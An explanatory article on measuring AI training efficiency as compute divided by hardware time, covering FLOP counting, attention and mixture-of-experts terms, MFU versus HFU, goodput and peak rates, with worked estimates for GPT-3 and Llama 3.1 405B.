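# Measuring AI training efficiency as compute divided by hardware time

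## Compute, hardware time and what efficiency means

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, through repeated arithmetic on a large body of data. A training run is one such process from start to finish. Companies and researchers commonly measure a run's efficiency by dividing the amount of arithmetic by the hardware time it took. The result is a speed, in operations per chip per hour. It measures how fast the hardware worked, not how good the resulting model is, although readers easily take "efficiency" to mean both.

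A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or one multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a training run. FLOP/s means FLOP per second and is a measure of speed, though many papers write "FLOPS" for both. Some papers give compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3, gives the model's training compute as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. This figure was calculated from the design of the run by multiplying 174.6 billion parameters by 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and then by six operations per parameter per token.

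Large training runs use accelerators, which are chips suited to this kind of arithmetic, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Hardware time is measured in chip-hours, or GPU-hours when the chips are GPUs. One chip-hour is one chip held for one hour, whether busy or idle. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the example of four GPUs used for five days, which makes 20 GPU-days. That equals 480 GPU-hours. Epoch AI points out a weakness of this unit, which is that today's chips can perform more arithmetic in 20 GPU-days than chips could ten years ago.

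Correcting for that requires the chip's peak rate, the highest FLOP/s that its specification lists for a given number format. Chips process 16-bit numbers faster than 32-bit ones. Epoch AI gives an average peak of 110 trillion FLOP/s (110 TFLOP/s) in the 16-bit format and 9.4 TFLOP/s in the 32-bit format for the hardware in papers from 2018. Real runs stay below the peak in any format, because memory delivers numbers more slowly than the processor could use them and because chips sit idle until data arrives from other chips over the network. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a run achieves.

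### The ratio and what is in it

A chip with peak rate p could perform 3,600 × p operations in an hour. At utilization U it performs 3,600 × U × p. A run of H chip-hours therefore has training compute F = H × 3,600 × U × p, and dividing by H gives the identity on which the rest of the subject depends:

F / H = 3,600 × U × p

The right-hand side contains a constant, the speed of the chip, and U, which mostly reflects engineering. It doesn't include the quality of the data or the accuracy of the finished model, so a run that went wrong halfway and produced a useless model can still have a high F/H. The size of the model matters only through U, since a model that spans many chips tends to lose more time to communication.

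The identity is true by definition, so any one of its four quantities can be calculated from the other three. This is useful, but it also makes it easy to mistake a calculated number for an observed one, as in the case of GPT-3.

By the usual account, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, for 14.8 days. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives both figures and uses them to estimate energy use. Together they make 3.55 million GPU-hours. Dividing GPT-3's training compute of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by that gives about 8.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per GPU-hour. Dividing again by 3,600 gives about 24.6 TFLOP/s per chip. The V100's peak rate is 125 TFLOP/s, so utilization is 19.6%.

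But the 14.8 days is not a measured time. Patterson and colleagues explain in an appendix where it came from. OpenAI had published the total compute and had told them privately that a V100 ran GPT-3 at 24.6 TFLOP/s. A press release from NVIDIA suggested 10,000 GPUs. From these they worked out how long the job would take:

3.14 × 10²³ / (10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.28 million seconds ≈ 14.8 days

Calculating GPT-3's utilization from the 14.8 days is circular and cannot confirm anything, because the result is just the throughput that OpenAI supplied, apart from rounding. The chip count is even less certain. Patterson and colleagues remark that 20 weeks on 1,000 GPUs would have served their purpose equally well, and Brown and colleagues mention only V100s on part of a cluster that Microsoft provided.

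The rate of 24.6 TFLOP/s still holds, as does the utilization of just under 20% that follows from it. The rate was measured, though it is reported here second-hand. The total of 3.55 million GPU-hours is less certain, though it does not depend on the chip count, since a tenth as many chips would take ten times as long. This total assumes that every chip kept up that rate throughout, so time lost to crashes, restarts or idle chips would presumably add to it. If OpenAI counted operations differently for its rate than for its total, the GPU-hours are off in the same proportion.

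Ignoring utilization altogether causes a much larger error. *Carbontracker* (2020), which presents a tool for tracking the energy use of training, divides the same 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP by a full peak rate of 130 TFLOP/s and gets 27,956 GPU-days. That is about 671,000 GPU-hours, less than a fifth of the figure above. Nearly all of the gap comes from assuming that the chips ran at peak speed. Smaller errors are also common. For example, Epoch AI cites Patterson and colleagues for a GPT-3 utilization of 25%, but they wrote that the V100s ran at 20% of peak.

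### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

Judging how well training worked requires holding the result fixed. Algorithmic efficiency is therefore defined by how little training compute a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. A method that reaches that level with half the FLOP of another is twice as efficient, whatever chips it runs on.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compares how much compute different networks needed to reach the performance of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a standard test in which a model labels photographs, AlexNet had the right label among its top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained most of the later networks themselves, counted the passes through the data each needed to match AlexNet, and multiplied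 by the FLOP per pass. AlexNet needed 3.1 teraflop/s-days (a teraflop/s-day is a thousandth of a petaflop/s-day). EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 0.069, a 44-fold reduction in seven years, which means efficiency doubled every 16 months.

The factor of 44 arises because EfficientNet-b0 took 22 times fewer passes through the data and used half as much compute per pass. Passes and compute per pass need not both fall. GoogLeNet, from 2014, used about 2.6 times as much compute per pass as AlexNet but needed 11 times fewer passes, which made it 4.3 times more efficient overall.

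The choice of level can change the measured gain considerably. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 passes and gained only 0.3 percentage points in the remaining 28. Hernandez and Brown note that the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold if training had stopped at 62 passes. The definition also doesn't work where no older method could reach the level with a feasible amount of compute. OpenAI's summary of the same work makes this point about new capabilities, where the first successful method may have reduced the compute required from "totally infeasible" to merely high, a reduction that no finite multiple describes.

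The same summary compares compute to dollars, which need adjusting for inflation. A fixed amount of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012, so compute totals from different years also need adjusting. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to some reference year or method. Hernandez and Brown estimate that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew by a factor of 7.5 million between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of the 300,000-fold growth they cite in the FLOP of the largest runs and the 25-fold gain in efficiency on their ImageNet measure by mid-2018. The estimate assumes that an efficiency gain in classifying photographs carries over to the largest runs of every kind, but Hernandez and Brown say it is unclear how far their trend generalizes to other tasks.

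### Three ways to cut hardware time

The two notions of efficiency meet in one formula. Write F(result) for the training compute that a method needs to reach a given result. The chip-hours to that result are then

H(result) = F(result) / (3,600 × U × p)

Hardware time falls if a better algorithm lowers F(result), better engineering raises U, or a faster chip raises p. These gains multiply, so a method that needs half the compute, run on a chip twice as fast at the same utilization, takes a quarter of the chip-hours.

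Three training runs reported by Patterson and colleagues illustrate the formula. All three reached the same accuracy in machine translation, and each used eight chips. One trained Transformer (Big), a version of the network design behind most language models, on P100 GPUs. Another trained the same network on Google's TPU v2. The third trained the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, also on the TPU v2. For these runs, the rate and time were measured and the compute is calculated from them, the reverse of the GPT-3 case. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, times and peak rates (19 TFLOP/s for the P100 and 46 for the TPU v2).

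| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Rate per chip (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Chip-hours | FLOP per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Big), P100 | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 6.7 | 35% | 672 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ |
| Transformer (Big), TPU v2 | 1.61 × 10¹⁹ | 28.8 | 63% | 156 | 1.04 × 10¹⁷ |
| Evolved Transformer, TPU v2 | 1.03 × 10¹⁹ | 24.0 | 52% | 119 | 8.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Moving Transformer (Big) from the P100 to the TPU v2 cut the chip-hours by a factor of 4.3. The TPU's higher peak rate accounts for a factor of 2.4, and higher utilization accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8. How close a program gets to the peak rate depends on the chip's design as well as the software, so the gain in utilization is not due to the engineers' skill alone.

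Switching to the Evolved Transformer on the same TPU v2 then saved almost another quarter of the chip-hours, but FLOP per chip-hour fell by 17%. The new network needed 36% less compute but kept the chips less busy, so chip-hours fell by less than compute did. Someone who ranked the two TPU runs by F/H would prefer the one that used more chip-hours to reach the same accuracy. This is the basic objection to using the ratio as a measure of training efficiency in any broad sense.

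Engineering can also change while the chip and the model stay the same. Epoch AI quotes admittedly subjective estimates from a report on AI timelines of 10% utilization for a team that does not optimize hard and 25% for a large project that tries to. Going from 10% to 25% would cut the chip-hours by a factor of 2.5 and raise F/H by the same factor. When the model, the data and the chip are all fixed, as they are here, F/H is a fair measure of training efficiency.

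### Who uses the ratio

Engineers who run a cluster usually know the peak rate of their chips, can count the operations, and want to find the utilization, U, because a low value means they are paying for capacity they do not use.

Cost analysts want the number of chip-hours, which they multiply by the price per chip-hour to get the cost of training. The cost of reaching a fixed result therefore depends on everything in the formula and on the price of renting chips. Hernandez and Brown give an example from DawnBench, a public contest that recorded the cost of training to a set accuracy. Entrants reduced the cost of matching the accuracy of ResNet-50, another image network, from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The FLOP needed for the same accuracy fell only by a factor of 10. The two figures don't cover exactly the same period, so they can't simply be divided, but changes in chips, cloud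 prices and utilization clearly accounted for a large part of the fall in cost.

Forecasters usually work outside the company that trained the model. They take the chip type and hours from a paper, look up the peak rate, assume a utilization, and solve the identity for F. Regulators are also interested in this calculation. The annex on training compute in the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models describes a hardware-based approach alongside one based on the model's architecture. Any error in the assumed utilization causes a proportional error in the compute estimate. Epoch AI suggests a default of 0.3 for large language models. Applied to 3.55 million V100-hours, that default gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, about 50% more than the figure OpenAI published.

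## How the operations and the hardware hours are counted

GPT-3's training compute was calculated as six times its number of parameters times its number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the arithmetic of a neural network but omits some of it, and publications differ over which operations to add back. They also differ over which hours to count as part of a run and which peak rate to compare the run with. Each of these choices changes the utilization figure, in some cases by a factor of two, even though the run's actual speed is the same.

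### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies it by weight matrices, which are tables of the model's parameters. For each token, the chip multiplies each parameter by one number from the list and adds the product to a running sum, so each parameter takes two operations per token. *Performance metrics*, part of the documentation for Google's MaxText training software, gives the general rule that multiplying a matrix of A rows and B columns by one of B rows and C columns takes 2ABC floating-point operations (FLOP). With A tokens and a weight matrix of B × C parameters, that is also two operations per parameter per token.

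This covers the forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters so that the error shrinks. For each matrix the backward pass needs to know how the error depends on the matrix's own entries. It also needs to know how the error depends on the numbers that entered the layer, because the layer before it uses that result in turn. Each of these takes a multiplication as large as the one in the forward pass, so the backward pass costs four operations per parameter and the whole step costs six:

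Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, count the operations in a standard layer matrix by matrix and get the same 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The matrices in a layer of width h have 12h² parameters in total. For these matrices, they count 24h² FLOP per token in the forward pass and 72h² for both passes. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, so its layer matrices have 173.9 billion parameters, nearly all of the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues used.

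Chip specifications count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but some software counts the pair as one. Dividing the software's count by the specified peak rate then gives half the true utilization.

The formula also ignores small items. Korthikanti and colleagues count only matrix multiplications and describe the result as a lower bound. The Kempner Institute's *MFU*, a documentation page for its training software, leaves out the table that holds each token's initial list of numbers, because the chip looks up entries in it without doing any arithmetic. In Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that table has 128,000 rows of 16,384 numbers, or 2.1 billion parameters, which is half a percent of the model's 405 billion.

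### The attention term

Attention is a larger omission. In this step each token's list takes in information from other tokens in the same sequence. The chip compares every token with every other and then forms a weighted sum of their lists. Both operations multiply tokens' lists by other tokens' lists, and no parameters take part, so a count of six per parameter misses them entirely. For each token in each layer, the comparison costs 2 × width × sequence length, and the weighted sum costs the same again. The backward pass doubles the forward cost as before, so four in the forward pass becomes twelve in total:

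FLOP per token = 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, and Meta trained it mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. The parameter term is 6 × 405 × 10⁹ = 2.43 × 10¹² FLOP per token. The attention term is 12 × 126 × 16,384 × 8,192 = 2.03 × 10¹¹, which adds about 8%. Meta later lengthened the sequences in stages to 131,072 tokens. At that length the attention term is 16 times as large, 3.25 × 10¹² FLOP per token, which is a third more than the parameter term.

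An NVIDIA benchmarking recipe gives 2.17 × 10¹⁶ model FLOPs for one 8,192-token sequence of this model. That is 2.65 × 10¹² FLOP per token, within 1% of the 2.63 × 10¹² from the formula.

Meta's own total appears to omit attention. The parameter term alone, times 15.6 trillion training tokens, is 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 3.8 × 10²⁵. Adding attention for sequences of 8,192 tokens would bring the total to 4.1 × 10²⁵. The same omission in GPT-3's total matters less, because its sequences had only 2,048 tokens and attention adds less than 3%.

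The amount of attention compute to add depends on whether all comparisons between tokens are counted. A language model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, so a causal mask stops each token from drawing on later ones. This makes about half of the comparisons unnecessary. MaxText used to count all of them and now counts half, which turns the 12 in the formula into a 6. Korthikanti et al. and the Kempner Institute count all the comparisons, and NVIDIA's figure for Llama fits only the full count. The table applies both conventions to the largest and smallest Llama 3.1 models.

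| Model | Sequence length | Attention as a share of the parameter term, all pairs | Same, causal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,192 | 8% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 131,072 | 134% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8,192 | 27% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 131,072 | 429% | 215% |

Attention accounts for a larger share of the operations in the smaller model because a layer's parameters grow with the square of the width, while attention operations grow only linearly with it. A rule of thumb for one model can therefore be wrong for another. The MaxText estimate is that attention makes up perhaps 90% of all operations at 128,000 tokens, but for Llama 3.1 405B the share at that length is 57%, even counting all pairs of tokens.

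Whether the count includes all token pairs or only the causal ones hardly matters on short sequences, but on long ones it can determine whether a run looks well engineered. Meta reports 380 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 38% of peak, for training Llama on sequences of 131,072 tokens, and gives no formula beside the figure. If that rate counts all pairs, counting only the causal ones would lower it to about 271 TFLOP/s, or 27%, for the same run. Even the causal count would be somewhat high, since Meta also used a mask that stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same sequence.

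Some models use sliding-window attention, in which a token draws only on a limited number of recent tokens. The number of operations per token then depends on the length of the window, and the formula above would overstate it. Llama 3 instead uses grouped-query attention, in which several of the parallel comparisons in a layer share stored data. The Kempner Institute does not lower the operation count for this, because the chip still performs every comparison and the sharing only reduces how much data it moves.

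### Active parameters

The formula so far assumes that every token uses every parameter, which isn't true in a mixture-of-experts model. Some layers of such a model contain many alternative blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The formula should count only the active parameters, which are the ones used to process a given token.

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active for each token. Its expert layers send each token to one of 128 experts and to one further expert that all tokens share. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate its operations by a factor of about 24. Llama 4 Behemoth has nearly two trillion parameters, of which 288 billion are active. Its parameter term is 6 × 288 × 10⁹ = 1.73 × 10¹² FLOP per token, less than that of Llama 3.1 405B,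 which has about a fifth as many parameters.

The Kempner Institute's code counts the experts that each token uses, adds any shared expert, and ignores the router, whose arithmetic is tiny by comparison. It applies the attention term to every layer, since attention doesn't depend on the experts. Its documentation treats a utilization above 55% on NVIDIA's H100 as a possible sign of double counting, and lists a wrong number of experts as one cause.

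### Model FLOPs and executed FLOPs

All of these formulas count model FLOPs, the operations that the model's mathematics requires. The chips often perform more, because the backward pass needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, and a large model produces too many of them to keep. Korthikanti and colleagues examined four models with between 22 billion and one trillion parameters and found that each needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on an NVIDIA A100, even when split across many chips.

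The usual remedy is to discard most activations and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. With full recomputation, the chips keep only the input to each layer. As NVIDIA's *Activation Recomputation* explains, they then run the layer's whole forward pass a second time. That costs two more operations per parameter, which raises the executed FLOPs from six to eight. There are accordingly two measures of utilization:

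MFU = model FLOPs per second / peak rate

HFU = executed FLOPs per second / peak rate

With full recomputation, HFU is 8/6 of MFU, so a run with 40% MFU has 53% HFU. If one team reports HFU and another reports MFU, two such runs will appear to differ by 13 percentage points even though they are equally fast.

Google's *Benchmarking FLOPs utilization on TPU v4* defines MFU as the number of tokens a system processes per second, divided by the number it would process at its peak rate. Google leaves out recomputation so that a higher MFU translates directly into faster training. Some earlier benchmarks of NVIDIA's Megatron software had included recomputation, so Google multiplied them by 0.75 (6/8) to make them comparable. The adjusted figures were 32–39%, so the originals must have been about 43–52%.

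MaxText expresses the same quantity, MFU, as the time a training step would take at peak speed divided by the time it does take. A training step is one forward and backward pass over a batch of data. At 25% MFU, a step takes four times as long as it would at peak speed. HFU can't be interpreted this way, because a programmer can raise it by having the chips repeat work.

Korthikanti and colleagues measured the training of a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, once with full recomputation and once with their own method. Their method recomputes only the comparisons and weighted sums in attention, which take up a lot of memory but require little arithmetic. For GPT-3, this would save 70% of the memory for activations and add 2.7% to the operations. They also spread some of the remaining activations across chips that had each been holding a full copy. The MFU figures below are theirs,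 and the other two columns follow from their formulas.

| Method, 530B model on 2,240 A100s | MFU | Executed FLOPs per model FLOP | HFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation | 42.1% | 1.33 | 56.1% |
| Selective recomputation | 54.2% | 1.02 | 55.1% |

The selective method trained the model 29% faster, and its higher MFU reflects that. The slower run has a slightly higher HFU because its chips were busy repeating work that the selective run avoided. HFU can help an engineer check whether the chips are idle, but it is a poor basis for comparing the speed of training runs.

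Operation counts can be converted exactly between the two measures, but computing time is not proportional to the number of operations. In a single layer of the 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9. The backward pass has twice as many operations but took well under twice as long, which Korthikanti and colleagues attribute to the chips exchanging data while they were still calculating. Repeating the forward pass lengthened the layer's total time by 39%, compared with the 33% expected from the operation count.

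MaxText gives two more reasons to avoid executed FLOPs. Counts from the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, include incidental steps such as rearranging data for experts, and they may be wrong for custom-written routines. At 8,192 tokens, the executed FLOPs for Llama 3.1 405B are close to the FLOPs the model requires, because Meta could fit training at that length in memory without recomputation.

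### Reserved hours, productive hours and goodput

A run's chip-hours can include all the time for which the chips were reserved, or only the time in which training moved forward. These totals differ because large runs stop often. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta recorded 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for example to update software, but the other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The chips have to work in step, so the failure of one GPU could stop a job running on 16,384 GPUs.

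After a failure, the run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model and the state of its training. The time between the failure and the restart is lost, and so is any work done since the checkpoint. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the work at risk, but each save can itself hold up the GPUs. Goodput is the share of reserved time that remains after all these losses:

Goodput = (reserved time − downtime − time spent saving − time spent on work later lost) / reserved time

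The Next Web's *AI training efficiency* uses the word more broadly. It starts from an efficiency metric that Google introduced, ML Productivity Goodput, and combines the losses above with MFU in a single score. Keeping them apart is more useful here, because they have different causes and engineers measure them differently. The Next Web itself recommends measuring MFU while training runs steadily, leaving out warm-up, evaluations, long pauses for checkpoints and recovery from failures. An MFU measured this way contains none of the lost time. To get utilization over all reserved hours, one has to multiply it by goodput, and the identity for operations per chip-hour becomes

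F / H = 3,600 × goodput × MFU × p

where H is reserved chip-hours and p is the peak rate. If H covers only productive hours, the goodput factor drops out.

Some problems lower MFU without affecting goodput. Meta describes chips that keep working but run slowly, and a single slow chip can delay thousands of others. Training continues, so the time counts as productive, but every step takes longer.

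Meta reports that the effective training time of Llama 3.1 405B, which it defines as the time spent on useful training divided by the elapsed time, was above 90%. If "useful training" excludes work that the chips had to repeat, Meta must have saved checkpoints considerably more often than once an hour. With hourly checkpoints, each unexpected stop would erase half an hour of training on average, so 419 stops in 54 days would waste 16% of the time, before counting restarts.

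### Which peak rate

A chip's peak rate depends on its version and the number format, so the chip's name alone is not enough to identify which peak to use. The Kempner Institute lists 989 TFLOP/s for the standard H100 in BF16, a 16-bit format, and about 1,979 in FP8, an 8-bit format. The PCIe version of the H100, which plugs into an ordinary server slot, has a peak of 756 in BF16. A BF16 rate of 380 TFLOP/s would be 38% of peak on the standard chip and 50% on the PCIe version.

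Product sheets often list a still higher "sparse" peak. It assumes that the chip skips half of the multiplications in a matrix, which NVIDIA's recent data-centre chips can do when zeros occur in a fixed pattern. Ordinary training uses dense matrices, which lack this pattern, so the dense peak is the correct divisor. The H100's sparse 16-bit peak is easily mistaken for a dense one because it equals the dense 8-bit peak, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s. Using that figure for a 16-bit run gives half the true utilization.

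The efficiency figure depends heavily on which number format's peak rate is used. Meta says that it pre-trained Llama 4 Behemoth in FP8 on 32,000 GPUs and achieved 390 TFLOP/s per GPU. Meta doesn't name the GPU there, but if it was the standard H100, the rate is 39% of the 16-bit peak and 20% of the 8-bit peak. The Kempner Institute advises using the peak for the format that most of the matrix multiplications use, so 20% is the better figure for a run that Meta describes as FP8.

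Utilization could fall between the two figures, because training in FP8 usually leaves some of the arithmetic in 16-bit formats, which can't run at the 8-bit rate. If 80% of Behemoth's operations used FP8 and the rest BF16, the highest possible average rate would be 1 / (0.8/1,979 + 0.2/989), or about 1,650 TFLOP/s, and utilization would be 24%. Meta doesn't give the actual split. It presents its throughput figure as evidence of "high model FLOPs utilization", which fits 39% much better than anything in the low twenties.

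FLOP per chip-hour avoids the question of which peak rate to use, because it depends only on the product of utilization and peak rate. Behemoth trained at 390 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 1.40 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. Llama 3.1 405B trained in BF16 on 16,384 GPUs at 400 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour. Meta therefore got slightly less arithmetic out of each GPU with Behemoth, despite moving to FP8, which has twice the peak rate of BF16. This doesn't show that FP8 brought no benefit, because Behemoth ran on twice as many GPUs and is a mixture-of-experts model, both of which can make it harder to keep chips busy.

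A specified peak also assumes a certain clock speed, the number of cycles that the chip completes per second. A chip near its power or temperature limit lowers its clock speed, which lowers the peak it can actually reach. Meta saw the throughput of Llama 3.1 405B vary by 1–2% over the day because higher midday temperatures affected the GPUs' clock speeds. That figure covers only the daily variation, so it would not include throughput lost by a chip that stayed below its specified clock speed day and night.

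Engineers can measure a chip's achievable peak by timing large matrix multiplications on it. If the chip reaches only 80% of its specified peak, a training run at 40% of the specified peak is at 50% of the achievable one. The 50% figure is a fairer guide to how much better software could do. Korthikanti and colleagues define MFU by the theoretical peak, however, so this figure isn't MFU. It is also hard to compare across studies because the measured peak depends on the test.

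### Llama 3.1 405B from its total hours

Meta has published enough about Llama 3.1 405B to calculate its utilization from the totals and compare the result with the utilization it measured. The training compute of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The hours come from Meta's model card, a summary that accompanies the model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page, and NVIDIA both reproduce the card's figure of 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Dividing gives

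3.8 × 10²⁵ / 30.84 × 10⁶ = 1.23 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour

which is 342 TFLOP/s, or 35% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak. But Meta reports an MFU of 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384 GPUs, and 38% for the long sequences. Even the lowest of these is above 35%.

Lost time explains part of the gap. The model card gives the total GPU time required for training, which presumably includes interruptions, while the reported MFU probably describes steady running. If MFU is typically 41% during steady running and goodput is 90%, utilization over all hours should be about 37%.

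Attention can explain the rest, because the total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ leaves it out and Meta's measured rates may include it. The table below recalculates utilization under each way of counting. Its last column divides the average rate by 400 TFLOP/s, Meta's figure for 16,384 GPUs, to give the goodput Meta would have needed if that figure counted operations in the same way.

| Operations counted | Training compute (FLOP) | Average over all GPU-hours (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak | Implied goodput |
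|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters only | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 342 | 35% | 86% |
| Plus attention, causal pairs | 3.95 × 10²⁵ | 356 | 36% | 89% |
| Plus attention, all pairs | 4.11 × 10²⁵ | 370 | 37% | 92% |

Only the full count agrees with Meta's statement that effective training time was above 90%. This suggests, though not strongly, that Meta included all pairs in its measured rates and left attention out of its published total. All three rows assume sequences of 8,192 tokens throughout, although Meta trained on about 800 billion tokens at greater lengths. If all of those tokens had been in sequences of 131,072, the full count would rise by another 6%. The actual increase must be smaller, because Meta raised the length in six stages.

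Other unknowns would move the implied goodput in opposite directions. Some of the run used 8,192 GPUs at 430 TFLOP/s, and a higher typical rate would lower the implied goodput in every row. The GPU-hours might also include the fine-tuning that followed pre-training, in which case fewer of them went into the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the implied goodput would be higher. The totals and the measured rates are therefore compatible. The 35% figure is utilization over all the GPU time Meta attributed to the model, while the 41% figure is utilization only while training was under way.

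### Equivalent GPU-hours

Comparing the hardware time of runs on different chips requires converting it to equivalent GPU-hours, which weight each hour by the chip's peak rate. The dense 16-bit peaks are 989 TFLOP/s for the H100, 312 for the A100 and 125 for the V100, so one H100-hour equals 3.2 A100-hours or 7.9 V100-hours.

Converted by peak rate, GPT-3's estimated 3.55 million V100-hours equal about 449,000 H100-hours. Llama 3.1 405B used 30.84 million H100-hours, 69 times as many, but its training compute was 121 times that of GPT-3. Compute grew more than hours because utilization over all hours, which the conversion ignores, rose from just under 20% to about 35%, a factor of 1.76 (69 × 1.76 ≈ 121).

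The weight given to each chip's hours depends on the number format. An H100's peak speed in FP8 is twice its 16-bit peak, and the A100 doesn't support FP8, so a team that can train in FP8 might count one H100-hour as 6.3 A100-hours. A ratio of peak speeds also doesn't account for memory or the network between chips, which affect how much of the extra speed a real run can use.

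## Utilization as a measure of engineering

While training was under way, Llama 3.1 405B ran at about 40% of its chips' peak rate, and many recent models run at less. The missing operations disappear in several places. *Piper*, which models the training of mixture-of-experts networks, splits utilization into two factors:

MFU = (share of the peak reached while computing) × (share of the step spent computing)

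*Piper* (2026) gives the share of a step spent computing as 1 − b − C, where b is the share lost to idle pipeline stages and C is the share lost to communication. Suppose chips reach 70% of their peak while computing, but spend 15% of each step idle in a pipeline and another 15% waiting for data from other chips. They compute for 70% of the step, so their MFU is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%.

### Slow memory and small batches

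A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can calculate with them. *LatentMoE* (2026) gives a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second for the GB200, part of Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation after the H100's. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia Blackwell Perf TCO Analysis* puts the GB200's peak 16-bit speed at 2,500 TFLOP/s. The chip therefore has to perform about 310 operations for every byte it moves, or memory bandwidth will limit its speed.

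Adding two lists of numbers falls far short of that. For each addition, the chip reads two 16-bit numbers and writes one, a total of six bytes, so memory bandwidth limits it to about 1.3 trillion additions per second, or 0.05% of the peak. Every layer contains similar steps, such as rescaling a token's list of numbers. They add almost nothing to the model FLOPs but take considerable time.

Engineers reduce this loss by fusing several steps into one kernel, a program that runs on the chip. Intermediate results then stay in a small, fast memory on the chip instead of going to main memory and back. The best-known fused kernel is FlashAttention. Without it, the chip writes out a table of every comparison between tokens. For a sequence of 8,192 tokens, this table has 67 million entries, and each layer needs many such tables. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks and keeps only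 running totals. The same model FLOPs take less time, so MFU rises.

Matrix multiplications can run much closer to the peak because the chip uses each parameter for every token in the batch. But this only works if the batch is large enough. In a 16-bit format, the 2ABC FLOP for A tokens and a matrix of B × C parameters require moving at least 2(AB + BC + AC) bytes:

FLOP per byte = ABC / (AB + BC + AC)

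*LatentMoE* uses Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, as its example. Each layer has 128 experts, with matrices of 4,096 × 1,536, and sends each token to eight of them. By the formula, an expert must process about 430 tokens at a time before a GB200 can reach its peak. If one chip held all 128 experts and processed 4,096 tokens, each expert would get 256 on average, and memory would limit the chip to two-thirds of its peak.

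NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that matrix multiplications take about 70% of the execution time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model (one in which every token uses all the parameters), but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. Outside attention, nearly all model FLOPs are matrix multiplications, so utilization could not go much above these shares even if every multiplication ran at full speed.

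The GPU can also finish a small multiplication before the server's CPU has launched the next one. NVIDIA addresses this with kernels that run many experts' multiplications together and with CUDA Graphs, which record a sequence of launches and replay it with a single launch.

Splitting a dense model too finely has the same effect as using small experts. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes a GPT-3 benchmark that divides each layer over four GPUs, although eight share a fast connection. Using all eight would have cut the model's width of 12,288 into pieces of 1,536, leaving less arithmetic for each byte moved.

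### Communication between chips

Expert parallelism, which places different experts on different chips, solves the small-batch problem. If 64 GPUs share the 128 experts of a Qwen3 layer and each GPU processes 4,096 tokens, every expert receives about 16,000 tokens. But the tokens now have to travel to their experts and back, an exchange known as all-to-all.

By NVIDIA's formula, each GPU in a group of n sends tokens × experts per token × width × (n − 1)/n numbers. Here that is 132 million numbers, or 264 megabytes in a 16-bit format, and the same again for the return trip. NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between nearby GPUs, carries 900 gigabytes per second in each direction on the GB200, so both trips take about 0.6 milliseconds. The experts' arithmetic in the forward pass would take 0.5 milliseconds at the peak rate. Through an ordinary network card at 50 gigabytes per second, the two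 trips would take 10.6 milliseconds, over twenty times as long as the arithmetic. Real systems avoid the worst delays, but NVIDIA still found that unoptimized all-to-all traffic can take up to 60% of training time when a model's experts span several servers.

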